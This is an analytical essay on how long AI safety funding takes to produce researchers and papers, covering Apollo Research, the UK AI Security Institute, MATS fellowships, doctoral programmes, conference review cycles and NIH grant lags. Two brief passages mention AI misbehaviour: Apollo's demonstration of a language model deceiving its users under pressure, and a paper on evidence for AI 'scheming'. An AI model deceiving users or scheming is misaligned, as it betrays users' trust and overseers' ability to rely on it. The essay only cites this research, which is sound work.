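| Government body (UK AI Security Institute) | Money announced, April 2023 | 23 technical researchers in 9 months | 6 months for demonstrations, 13 for a technical post |

A company that reassigns staff to safety work doesn't have to advertise the job, wait out a notice period or, usually, arrange a visa. MATS Research found that AI companies rely heavily on internal hiring for the engineers who put safety research into their products, because this work requires knowledge of the company's systems. But a reassignment adds a safety researcher to the field only if the person was working on something else before.

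Arcadia Impact could move quickly because it already had an office, managers and a programme that trained researchers. It had also worked with the AI Security Institute before the institute funded the new team. Draganov, who went on to lead the team, was in Arcadia's training programme and helped with the funding application. The team's members now work closely with the institute's own alignment researchers, who can presumably share some of the supervision.

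Much of Apollo Research's recruitment happened before its launch, which makes its start look almost as fast as a company's. Many of its eight starting members had already worked together, and one was due to join a few months later. An existing nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, acted as its fiscal sponsor, which meant Apollo could receive donations through it and begin work before settling its own legal structure. By November 2023, Apollo had produced a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit, and an accompanying paper, in which a language model deceived its users under pressure.

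The team then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, or roughly one newcomer for each person already there, which is within the limit of two a year in the example above. Its interpretability work, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, took longer to appear, for reasons that faster hiring would not have changed. Apollo kept this work private for six months because it worried that publishing would help others build more capable AI, and it published three papers by the end of its first year. One project tried to develop a new theory and method in about nine months and proved too ambitious.

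The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023) announced funding for the country's AI taskforce on 24 April, before the taskforce had a chair. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, when the department had one researcher working on the most advanced AI. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that after "just 11 weeks" its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience. This was 19 weeks after the government announced the funding.

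Combined experience is an odd measure of a team because one veteran can add as much as several younger researchers. The taskforce's combined experience rose to 150 years by the end of October, according to its second progress report. Around then, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 researchers. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counts 23 technical researchers in early February 2024 and reports a combined experience of 168 years in January. If both figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years each. The institute could grow faster than the 24-post example allows because it hired experienced people, some from AI companies and universities. Some later left, including David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the team and went back to academic work and advocacy after six months.

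By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical staff (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). Thirty people on £145,000, the top pay for most staff in 2026, would cost about £4.4 million a year. Researchers' salaries were therefore clearly a small part of the £100 million, which also had to cover computing and projects in public services. The institute had aimed for 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024, and its *About* page now lists more than 100 technical staff.

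The institute's first technical post, also in May 2024, came almost 13 months after the funding. Before then, its researchers had given demonstrations at the November 2023 summit, with contributions from outside groups such as Apollo Research, and by February 2024 they were testing unreleased models. The institute shares much of its research only with selected companies and government agencies, so counting its publications would make the team look slower than it was.

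### Does a pool of trained applicants make hiring fast?

A funder might expect new money to turn into working teams within weeks if hundreds of people have already learned to do AI safety research. Apollo's one or two weeks of onboarding and Arcadia's four months support this view. The pool is also large, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone.

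A pool of trained applicants shortens the search and onboarding, but does less to reduce the need for supervision. Employers told MATS Research that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close guidance. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. If most graduates still need a supervisor, the organisation in the 24-post example would have 12 people in its first year no matter how many graduates applied.

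The fast cases are also unusual. Apollo started with colleagues who already agreed on a research plan, and Arcadia hired seven researchers at once, which Draganov and Robertson call highly unusual. Four months is probably a reasonable estimate for an organisation that already has a leader, an office and supervisors, but a group that still has to find them should expect to take longer.

Training people also takes time, and somebody usually has to pay for it. Suppose a nonprofit gets a grant in February 2023, hires someone in April straight from a 2022 fellowship, and publishes that person's first paper in November. The paper comes out nine months after the grant, and the grant could have been a response to ChatGPT. But the paper also depended on the fellowship, which someone decided to fund before ChatGPT was released.

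## Fellowships and doctorates: waiting for the next intake

Fellowships and doctoral programmes admit people on fixed dates, so money that arrives between those dates has to wait. As with funding rounds, the average wait is half the gap between intakes, or six months for a programme with one intake a year and two months for one with three.

These averages hold only when the intakes are evenly spaced. A programme with three intakes a year, separated by gaps of three, three and six months, has an average wait of two and a quarter months. Half the year falls in the long gap, where the average wait is three months, and half in the short gaps, where it is a month and a half.

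After the application deadline, a fellowship programme needs time to choose people. MATS Research runs MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. In 2024, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed a deadline 10 weeks before the summer programme began. The current *Frequently asked questions* page lists a deadline 19 weeks before the winter 2027 programme starts.

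| Programme | Deadline | First day | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2024 | 7 April 2024 | 17 June 2024 | 10 |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 6 October 2024 | 6 January 2025 | 13 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 June 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 16 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 6 September 2026 | 19 January 2027 | 19 |

In 2026 MATS went from two intakes a year to three. If the intakes are evenly spaced, this cuts the average wait for a deadline from three months to two, but the longer selection process more than cancels the gain. Someone who decided to apply on a random day would wait an average of a little over five months to start under the summer 2024 timetable, and nearly six and a half under the winter 2027 one.

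Some applicants wait longer still. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, selects fellows through a trial period. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) set his applicants a deadline of 23 December. About 32 would do a five-week online programme in February and March, and about eight of those would start the main research phase on 1 June, more than five months after the deadline.

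About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026). With about 18 applicants for each place, MATS could probably use extra money to run a larger cohort without first attracting more applicants, if it could find enough mentors. But the money would have to arrive before MATS made its offers, which it planned to send in early to mid-November for winter 2027. A grant that arrived in December would probably have to fund a later cohort.

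Rejected applicants who try again must wait for the next intake. MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. Some fellows therefore started trying to enter the field at least one intake before the one they joined.

### From application to paper and job

The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort is a useful case because MATS followed some of its fellows for almost a year after they started. Applications closed on 17 November 2023.

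| Event | Date | Months after deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Main programme starts | January 2024 | 2 |
| Main programme ends | March 2024 | 4 |
| Extension starts | 1 April 2024 | 4½ |
| Extension ends | 25 July 2024 | 8 |
| Follow-up on careers | December 2024 | 13 |

The ten-week main programme was rarely long enough to finish a paper. Fellows told MATS that by the end they had only started to build momentum and were far from having results they could publish. They used the four-month extension to complete their experiments and write them up, often with a conference deadline in mind.

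Fifty fellows applied for the extension and 36 got in. They needed a good research plan, their mentor's support and outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. A paper that began in the main programme and ended in the extension could therefore depend on two funding decisions made months apart. The main programme ended about two weeks before the extension began, and the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time had recently been 29 days. A fellow who waited until the end of the main programme to apply for a grant would probably have started the extension without an answer.

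MATS now arranges this money itself, so fellows no longer need a separate grant. The extension has also grown to 6–12 months, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for it. A winter 2027 fellow will finish the extension about 14 to 20 months after the application deadline, compared with eight months for the 2024 group. The first paper may not take that much longer, since fellows can publish partway through.

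About 75% of the 36 extension fellows published something, which could be a paper, a blog post or a piece of software. MATS gives two different figures for how many had a peer-reviewed paper. In the summary of its retrospective, it gives 57% of those who published, which would be about 15 people, or two fifths of the cohort. Later in the retrospective, it gives 57% of the whole cohort, or about 21 people.

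Eighteen fellows, half the cohort, took part in the follow-up on careers five months after the extension. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and four more were doing some work related to it. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates and three had no paid position. MATS gives the share at established safety organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another, which would be one person or three. One fellow had co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so, although many had hoped to. The fellows who didn't take part may have done better or worse.

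Many fellows in this group seem to have published before they got a job, so the fellowship would show up in counts of papers before counts of people employed in the field. The six independent researchers would also need more grants, and would have to wait for funders again.

An earlier survey by MATS covered its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. A little under half of all alumni replied, and 68% of these 72 people had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers share their work. A database of academic papers would miss most of these posts.

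The same survey asked whether MATS had changed when people published. Only 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. But 78% thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. If they are right, the fellowship mainly led to additional work rather than speeding up work that would have happened anyway. These answers are guesses about what people would otherwise have done, and alumni grateful to MATS may have been more willing to respond.

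At the pace of the 2024 group, someone who applied for a short fellowship in response to ChatGPT could just about have produced a paper in 2023. If they had decided to apply on the day of the release, they would have waited three months on average for a deadline and finished the extension about eight months later, at the end of October 2023. Even then, MATS's funders may have committed the money for that cohort before the release.

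### Why recent cohorts seem to publish less

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many fellows from each cohort have published. It names no author, but whoever wrote it probably works for MATS or was helping it. It belongs to a set of analyses dated 10 May 2026 that use MATS's application records and mentors' evaluations, which outsiders don't normally have, and that recommend changes to MATS's next selection round. It is a working document with some inconsistencies. For example, one table lists 12 published fellows in the newest cohort and another lists 13, though this hardly affects the large differences between cohorts.

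The analysis groups fellows by the last phase they took part in. In cohort 6, for example, row 6.0 covers people who did only the main programme, and row 6.1 covers those who went on to the extension. The table below shows how many in each group had at least one publication.

| Cohort | Main programme only | Took the extension | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 57 of 75 (76%) |
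| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | Not yet separate | Not yet separate | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The publication rate falls from 94% to 80% and then 63% down the extension column, and it is 14% for cohort 9. Most of this apparent decline probably comes from right-censoring, rather than from MATS choosing weaker people or training them badly. Right-censoring also made EA Funds' turnaround times look too short. Fellows in cohort 6 had almost two years to publish before the count, while those in cohort 9 had about six months at most, and many of their papers didn't exist yet.

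The 14% also isn't comparable with the extension column, because cohort 9 includes everybody who did the main programme, including some who would later take the extension and move to a 9.1 row. Fellows who take the extension get months of extra research time, but they also tend to have strong projects and their mentors' support, so they would probably publish more than the others even without it.

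The last column is fairer because it combines both groups for every cohort. Cohorts 6 and 7 have almost the same rate, even though cohort 6 had about half a year longer to publish. So most fellows who are going to publish may have done so within about 16 months of starting. But the cohorts differ in more than time. Only 33 of 51 fellows (65%) in cohort 5 had published, even though that cohort had the longest to do so.

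Two measurements of cohort 8 give a rough idea of how quickly publication rates change. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 33% of the 18 respondents who took the extension had a publication. By the 2026 count, 63% of all 75 had one. The samples differ, but alumni who answer such surveys tend to be more successful, so the true rate in 2025 may have been lower than 33%.

An analyst can correct for right-censoring by estimating what share of the eventual output should have appeared by now. If a fifth of the fellows in older cohorts who ever published had done so by cohort 9's current stage, cohort 9's 12 published fellows would imply an eventual total of 60 (12 ÷ 0.2), or 69% of the cohort. But the total depends heavily on that share. It would be 80 if the share were 15% and 48 if it were 25%. The correction is therefore least reliable for the newest cohorts, which have the most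 output still to come.

Comparing cohorts at the same age avoids this problem. Cohort 8 had about 11 months between its start and the May 2026 count, so the fair test is whether cohort 9 has reached 59% at the same point, about the end of 2026.

Citation counts are even more misleading for recent work, because a paper has to come out before anyone can cite it. Fellows in the cohort 6 extension group averaged about 38 citations each, while those in cohort 9 averaged about two. MATS advertises totals of 446 fellows and more than 150 papers over four years, but dividing the papers by the fellows would treat people who had just finished the same as those who had had years to publish.

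### Doctorates start once a year

American computer science departments typically close applications in December, make offers by spring and start new students in August or September. If money for a new student arrives on a random day, the next deadline is six months away on average, and the student starts almost nine months after that. If the money arrives just after a deadline, the student starts about 20 months later. A professor can shorten the delay by using the money for a student the department has already admitted.

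People who received American computer science doctorates in 2024 had started their doctoral programmes a median of 5.7 years earlier, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The median was 6.8 years from when they first entered graduate school, which for some meant a separate master's degree. Across science and engineering, the median time from starting a doctoral programme barely changed in a decade, from 5.7 years in 2014 to 5.6 in 2024, according to the centre's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

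These medians are backward lags, so if the number of new students has been growing, they make the doctorate look shorter than it is. They also leave out students who quit.

Doctoral students usually publish well before they graduate, but there seems to be no official figure for how long the first paper takes. The examples below assume 18 months, which allows time for courses and choosing a topic. Students who arrive with research experience could publish much sooner.

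If a funder reacted to ChatGPT by approving money for a new doctoral student in January 2023, the December application deadline would already have passed. The student would apply in December 2023, start in September 2024 and post a first paper in about March 2026. At the median pace, the student would finish the degree in about May 2030.

### Two doctoral fellowships for AI safety

Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students supported 40 people in five yearly classes from 2018 to 2022. The 2022 class seems to have been the last. Asya Bergal announced that round on 15 October 2021 (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*), with applications due two weeks later. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) dates the award to April 2022, six months after the announcement. A new student would have started that autumn, about 11 months after the announcement.

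The first class started research much sooner than a class of new students would have, because six of the seven fellows in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) were already doing doctorates. Aditi Raghunathan was in her second year at Stanford, and Chris Maddison was studying at Oxford while working at DeepMind. Only Michael Janner had not started. At the 2024 median time to graduation, a student who began in autumn 2018 would graduate in mid-2024, and one who began two years earlier would graduate in mid-2022. No public list appears to give the fellows' actual graduation dates.

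Some fellows were close to the end of their degrees. Adam Gleave was a fifth-year doctoral candidate when Open Philanthropy named him in the 2022 class. An award at that stage can fund a student's final papers, but it can't have influenced their decision to start a doctorate or, in most cases, their choice of subject.

The fellowship funded doctoral students only up to their fifth year, according to GradFund, a Rutgers University funding guide. That is about eight months less than the median student needs, although Bergal's announcement mentioned possible renewals. The announcement also invited students who already had funding to apply. For them, the award might change what they studied or whom they met without adding a researcher to the field.

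Interest in the fellowship grew well before ChatGPT. It had more than 180 applicants for the 2018 class and 397 for the 2021 class, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021). Open Philanthropy chose ten fellows in 2020 but only four in 2021, even though applications rose slightly, so class size is a poor measure of student interest.

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship has a similar purpose. It is run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies and has run fellowships since 2021. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship is open to doctoral students who plan to work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe) and to existing students who would otherwise have no money to work on it. The fellowship therefore pays for changes of topic as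 well as for new doctorates.

New students in the Buterin programme could hardly have started before autumn 2021. At the median pace, the earliest of them would not finish until mid-2027. Any fellows who have already graduated were therefore probably partway through a doctorate when they got the award, or finished unusually fast. A count of graduates in 2026 would leave out most of the new researchers the programme was meant to create.

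Adding up the two funders' lists would also count some people twice. A few of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows held the Buterin postdoctoral fellowship as well, and the two funders split the cost equally.

The Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowships to reconsider them, with no date for resuming them. The last deadline for technical doctoral students was 21 November 2025. A student from that round who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 would graduate in about 2032, so the programme could still be producing graduates more than six years after it stopped taking applications.

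### New students, students who switch and new professors

A doctoral student who switches to AI safety can publish on it years before someone who has yet to apply. In the table, a funder approves three grants in January 2023. One supports an existing student, who takes three months to change topic and another year to write a paper. Another supports a new student, who follows the timetable above. The third pays for a new professor, who starts in September 2024 but can't recruit students until the following admissions round.

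| Whom the grant supports | Start of research | First paper | First degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing doctoral student | April 2023 | April 2024 | Depends on when they began |
| New doctoral student | September 2024 | March 2026 | May 2030 |
| New professor's first student | September 2025 | March 2027 | May 2031 |

There are no good published figures for new professors in AI safety, so the dates in that row depend on the assumptions. The first papers may come sooner if the professor writes alone, takes over a colleague's students or hires a postdoctoral researcher, or later if the university needs more than one hiring season to find someone. Even if the university hires in the first season, the professor's first student publishes more than four years after the funder's decision. The professor may then train students for decades, and any evaluation in the grant's first ten years would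 miss most of them.

None of the three grants leads to a paper in 2023. Students who already had money could react to ChatGPT sooner, because they only needed their supervisor to agree to a new topic. A student who switched in December 2022 and took a year to produce a paper would have had one by the end of 2023. This kind of growth wouldn't appear in grant data, because no funder would have had to decide anything.

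A short fellowship can prompt a doctoral student to switch to safety research. One respondent to the survey of MATS's first four programmes had gone back to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to build it around an idea from the fellowship. Another was about to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic's safety research. A count of newly awarded doctorates would include the first person only years after the change of topic, and would miss the second unless they went back and finished.

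### Nineteen years, or about one

Chris Leong, who worked on bringing people into AI safety, worried that this kind of work takes too long to pay off. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined starting a local AI safety group:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Develop good activities | 2 |
| Expand the group | 2 |
| Run it at full size | 5 |
| Members become capable researchers | 5 |
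| Members do research | 5 |
| Total | 19 |

The figures are hypothetical, and the total is the time until the group has had its full effect. Useful work would begin much earlier. People who join in year four, the first year at full size, would become capable researchers in year nine. If people join at a steady rate until year nine and work at a steady pace, half of the research would be complete by year 14. Leong also assumed that the first activities would have some effect, so the small early groups would produce some researchers even sooner.

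A commenter called Justis questioned the five years of preparation. Justis thought many leading safety researchers had done strong work almost immediately or "after just a year or so of spinning up", but added that this might be wrong. With one year of preparation instead of five, Leong's total falls to 15 years, and the first people to join at full size are doing useful research in year five.

Studying today's leading researchers probably understates how long preparation takes, because people who need six years may still be preparing and those who gave up are left out. The MATS figures avoid some of this bias because they include fellows who never published. They give Justis some support, since 59% of cohort 8 had published within about a year of starting.

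But MATS fellows aren't typical members of a local group. Selection is very competitive, and 60% of the alumni in the survey of the first four programmes already had a master's degree or a doctorate, so much of their preparation had happened before MATS. Leong counts from when a student first joins a group, and Justis seems to count from when a person enters the field, so part of their disagreement may be about which years to count. A first publication is also a lower bar than being a capable researcher, and some employers doubted that three-month projects showed independence.

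Another commenter, Thomas Woodside, argued that recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all if human-level AI were only five years away. Woodside thought outreach to established machine-learning researchers, executives and policymakers would have a different timeline. For the researchers, this fits the doctoral examples, where people who already know how to do research publish first. Leong accepted that outreach to senior people could be faster but thought they had less time and were often less open to new ideas.

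If someone had founded Leong's hypothetical group in January 2023 in response to ChatGPT, it would reach full size in January 2027. The first people to join once it had reached that size would become capable researchers in 2028 if Justis is right about the preparation time, or in 2032 if Leong is.

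## From finished research to a counted publication

The same result can become public several times over more than a year, but the lags so far have mostly ended with a first paper and treated it as having a single date. In the example below, a team finishes some AI safety research on 1 August 2026 and wants to present it at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences. The example is invented, except for the conferences' deadlines and decision dates.

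| Event | Date | Months after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Mid-August 2026 | ½ |
| Submission to ICLR | 25 September 2026 | 2 |
| Preprint | Early October 2026 | 2 |
| Rejection by ICLR | 16 December 2026 | 4½ |
| Submission to ICML | 22 January 2027 | 6 |
| Acceptance by ICML | 3 May 2027 | 9 |
| Presentation and proceedings | August 2027 | 12 |
| Entry in a database | February 2028 | 18 |

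A team at an AI company might also publish a report on the company's website, as OpenAI did with its weak-to-strong paper.

### Three deadlines a year

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline in May, ICLR followed in September, and ICML comes next in January.

| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 82 |
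| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 101 |

The conference dates allow authors rejected by one conference to submit to the next. They had one day between NeurIPS's decisions and ICLR's deadline, and will have about five weeks between ICLR's decisions and ICML's deadline. If ICLR had kept the previous year's decision date of 22 January, authors would have heard on the day of ICML's deadline.

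Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to the conferences, are quicker. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS suggested a submission date of 29 August, with an answer by 29 September.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each accept about a quarter of submissions. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of 21,575 submissions. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers in 2026, or 26.6% (ICML, 2026). It had received only 4,990 submissions in 2020 (Stelmakh, 2020, *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process*). ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, while its submissions rose by more than two thirds (ICLR fact sheet, 2026).

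Acceptance rates depend on which papers are counted. In a retrospective on its 2026 reviews, ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 submissions, often presumably after seeing poor reviews. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision, which is 27% of all submissions. The 27% figure is the better guide for someone about to submit, because a withdrawn paper also uses up an attempt.

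Deadlines also affect when preprints appear. Many authors finish a paper just before a deadline, and ICLR lets them post it on arXiv, the main preprint site, during review. We should therefore expect clusters of preprints in the weeks after each deadline, around May, late September to October, and late January to February. For example, the function-vectors preprint from David Bau's lab came out in October 2023, within a month of ICLR's deadline. Authors who wait for a decision before posting would add smaller clusters later.

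This makes it risky to compare neighbouring months. ICML's first deadline after ChatGPT's release was in late January 2023. If safety preprints were more common in February 2023 than in December 2022, the deadline could explain the rise even if ChatGPT had no effect. Comparing February 2023 with February 2022 is safer, although a conference moving its deadline can still distort the comparison.

### How long resubmission takes

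Most papers need more than one attempt. The simplest way to model this is to give every submission the same chance of acceptance, *p*, whatever happened to the paper before. A paper then collects (1 − *p*)/*p* rejections on average before it succeeds. If reviews take *d* months and authors submit every *m* months, the expected time from first submission to acceptance is:

*d* + *m*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If *d* and *m* are both four months and *p* is 0.25, the average paper gets three rejections, which take 12 months, and then needs four more months for the successful review, for a total of 16 months. Four months is a good value for *m*, since there are three deadlines a year, but slightly too long for *d*, since the reviews in the table above average about three and a half months.

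Many papers would be accepted sooner than the average. In this model, 58% are accepted within 12 months, while about 10% have still not been accepted after 32 months and eight rejections.

The assumption that every paper has the same chance of acceptance is weak. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. It rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee. A paper rejected three times is also more likely to be weak than one not yet reviewed, so its chance at the fourth attempt is probably below 25%.

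Some authors also give up. The table uses invented papers to show how much this matters. In every case, a quarter of the papers succeed at the first attempt.

| Papers and authors | Share eventually accepted | Average time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| All papers have a 25% chance, and authors never give up | 100% | 16 months |
| Half have a 45% chance and half 5%, and authors never give up | 100% | 44 months |
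| Half have a 45% chance and half 5%, and authors give up after three rejections | 49% | 7 months |

In the second row, the weak papers take 80 months on average, which raises the mean. In the third, most of them are never published, so they don't count towards the average. Measuring delays from published papers has the same problem, so publication looks quick partly because the slowest papers are missing.

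The simple model is still partly right, because reviewers disagree. ICML says that noisy scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers and hope for lucky reviews. ICLR mentions junior researchers who have built up a backlog of good papers after low-quality reviews. For these papers, the result of resubmitting depends partly on chance.

A new rule for ICLR 2027 could make some researchers wait longer to publish. Each author is allowed only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A newcomer with two rejected papers and no senior co-author can therefore send only one to ICLR, and the other has to wait about four months for ICML or go elsewhere. The rule shouldn't affect fellows whose mentors are co-authors and qualify as reviewers.

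### Gaps between preprint and publication

There seem to be no published averages for the time between preprint and publication in AI safety. The weak-to-strong paper took seven months from release to proceedings, which is about how long a paper should take if it is accepted at the first conference it is submitted to. ICML 2027 starts almost three months after its decisions, so the 16 months in the model would become about 19 if it counted the time until presentation instead of acceptance.

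Journals give a more systematic check. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 journal papers to be presented at its December 2026 conference, including 15 with web addresses from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Those addresses contain the year of submission and the volume number, which gives the year of publication because the journal publishes one volume a year. One of the 15 came out in the year of submission, eight in the following year and six in the year after that. The average is 1.3 calendar years, close to the model's 16 months. But the two figures measure different things, since the journal's delay comes from reviewing and revising a paper at one journal, while most of the model's comes from repeated rejection.

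Four other entries on the list link to preprints, which appeared 38 months (October 2023), 24 months (December 2024), 22 months (February 2025) and 10 months (February 2026) before the conference. The longest gap is for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. These gaps are longer than the delay to publication, because the journals accepted the papers before NeurIPS chose them. Few of the 88 papers are about safety, and the list includes only papers that journals accepted, so it leaves out work that authors abandoned.

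### Why safety researchers publish outside peer review

Many AI safety researchers publish on arXiv or on forums such as LessWrong, and some never submit their work to a conference. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, presents their reasons and the objections. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research under discussion.

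The most common reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too long when AI changes so quickly. ICLR's 82 days match his estimate. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers at all.

Speed is a good reason to share a result before review, but a weaker reason not to submit it, because researchers can post a preprint on the day they send the paper to a conference. Submitting still takes work, because they have to write in an academic style and answer reviewers.

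Researchers outside academia told David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, that they didn't publish papers because the people they wanted to reach were already their colleagues, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Adam Gleave, who founded the research group FAR.AI, added that most people have already seen the big papers on social media by the time a conference takes place.

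Critics worry that a small group of people who share funders, offices and friends can mistake its own assumptions for findings. Researchers who work on language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the venues where those methods were published. In one paper that Transformer discusses, researchers compare work on AI "scheming" with studies of ape language from 50 years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see. The researchers take the risk of scheming seriously and want stronger evidence for it.

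Peer review also helps people who can't judge the research themselves. ICLR's organisers say it gives non-experts a sign of credibility and helps institutions decide who gets jobs and grants. A funder that relies on forum posts needs another way to tell good work from bad, and may fall back on the opinions of people it already knows.

The field loses little when a paper skips a review that would have been careless. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and some academics now hand it to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned. A careful review is probably most valuable when a paper's first readers already believed its conclusion.

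Companies' own checks can also delay or stop a paper. In one article, a former OpenAI employee described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and researchers avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish. According to the article, companies tightened these checks from around 2022. Outsiders can't see when a company's researchers finished a paper, so they can't tell whether the research or the approval was slow.

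These habits affect any count of papers, because academic databases miss most forum posts. The share of work they miss may also change. Transformer reports that safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments. If researchers who once wrote forum posts start writing papers instead, the number of papers will rise even if the amount of research stays the same.

### One paper, three years

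Suppose a team submits a paper to ICLR in September 2022 and posts the preprint in October. The conference accepts it in January 2023 and presents it that May, and a database adds the conference version in 2024. Analysts could correctly date the paper to 2022, 2023 or 2024, depending on which event they count. Of these dates, only the preprint date shows that the paper can't have been a response to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022.

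A whole field's publication counts can shift in the same way. In the next table, the number of preprints doubles in 2023 and then stays level. Authors post them evenly through the year, and each appears in conference proceedings seven months later.

| Year | By preprint date | By proceedings date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| 2023 | 200 | 142 |
| 2024 | 200 | 200 |

The proceedings would show growth of 42% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, although all of it happened at the start of 2023. About 41% of the papers in the 2023 proceedings (58 of 142) were public as preprints in 2022, which could explain part of the one-year difference between ETO's count and the conference tally.

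Counting acceptances by decision date could also exaggerate growth in 2026, because that calendar year would include two ICLR conferences. ICLR announced one set of decisions in January and plans to announce the next on 16 December.

### Why the latest years look like a decline

Databases take time to find papers, match different versions and sort them by subject. Just before ICML opened in July 2026, the Munich machine-learning centre MCML (2026) still listed accepted papers as "To be published", though preprints were available. A database that relied on proceedings would not yet have included them.

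Publication counts for the latest years are always the least complete, which can make a field look like it is declining. In this example, true output grows by 20% every year, and the shares of papers already in the database are invented.

| Year | Papers published | Share in database so far | Papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,000 | 98% | 980 |
| 2023 | 1,200 | 95% | 1,140 |
| 2024 | 1,440 | 85% | 1,224 |
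| 2025 | 1,728 | 50% | 864 |

Growth in output seems to slow to 7% in 2024, and output seems to fall by 29% in 2025, because of the same right-censoring that makes recent MATS cohorts look unproductive. The simplest remedy is to leave out the last two years, in line with ETO's warning.

Another option is to scale up the newest counts, as with the MATS cohorts, using yearly copies of the database to estimate the share of papers still missing. This works only if the database keeps adding papers at the same speed. A change in its sources or its definition of safety could make the estimate unreliable.

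Missing papers make recent growth look smaller, so they can't explain ETO's large jump in 2023. The true rise may have been larger than ETO first reported. But a late update can also move papers between years. If a database has only the 2024 conference version of a paper and its 2023 preprint is added later, the earliest-year rule moves the paper to 2023, which raises the 2023 count and lowers the 2024 count.

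## Funding programmes followed from decision to output

Nobody seems to have followed a large set of AI safety grants from the funder's decision to the resulting papers. Researchers have done this for other sciences, mostly in the United States, where the big government funders keep public records of their grants and many papers list their grant numbers.

### Fifteen months, three years or four

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research for the American government. Boyack and Jordan (2011), in *Metrics Associated With NIH Funding*, matched articles to NIH grants using the grant numbers in the acknowledgements. Their data covered 1980 to 2009 and contained about 2.6 million records. The median time from a new grant to publication was three years.

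Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, found a much shorter lag at the same funder. They measured the time from each project's official start to its earliest linked paper for 27,016 research grants that NIH first awarded between 2008 and 2014. The average was 15.2 months. Only 2.4% of the grants had no paper within five years.

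Both figures can be right, because Riley and colleagues timed only the first paper from each grant, while Boyack and Jordan's figure probably describes typical papers. One grant usually leads to many papers, and the grants Riley and colleagues studied averaged 17. If a grant led to five papers, published after 15, 28, 36, 45 and 60 months, the first would take 15 months and the median three years. A yearly count of a field's papers includes later papers as well as first ones, so 15 months would underestimate the age of the grants behind it.

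The lag also depends on the kind of research. Behavioural and social science projects took an average of 22.4 months to produce a first paper, and the rest took 13.6. Research on people takes longer because scientists have to get ethical approval and recruit participants. Outside the behavioural and social sciences, projects that studied neither people nor animals took 12.4 months. AI safety experiments on language models are probably most like these. But Riley and colleagues measured from the start of the project, and our imaginary professor's researcher started work nine months after the funder's decision, so the first paper would come about 21 months after the decision.

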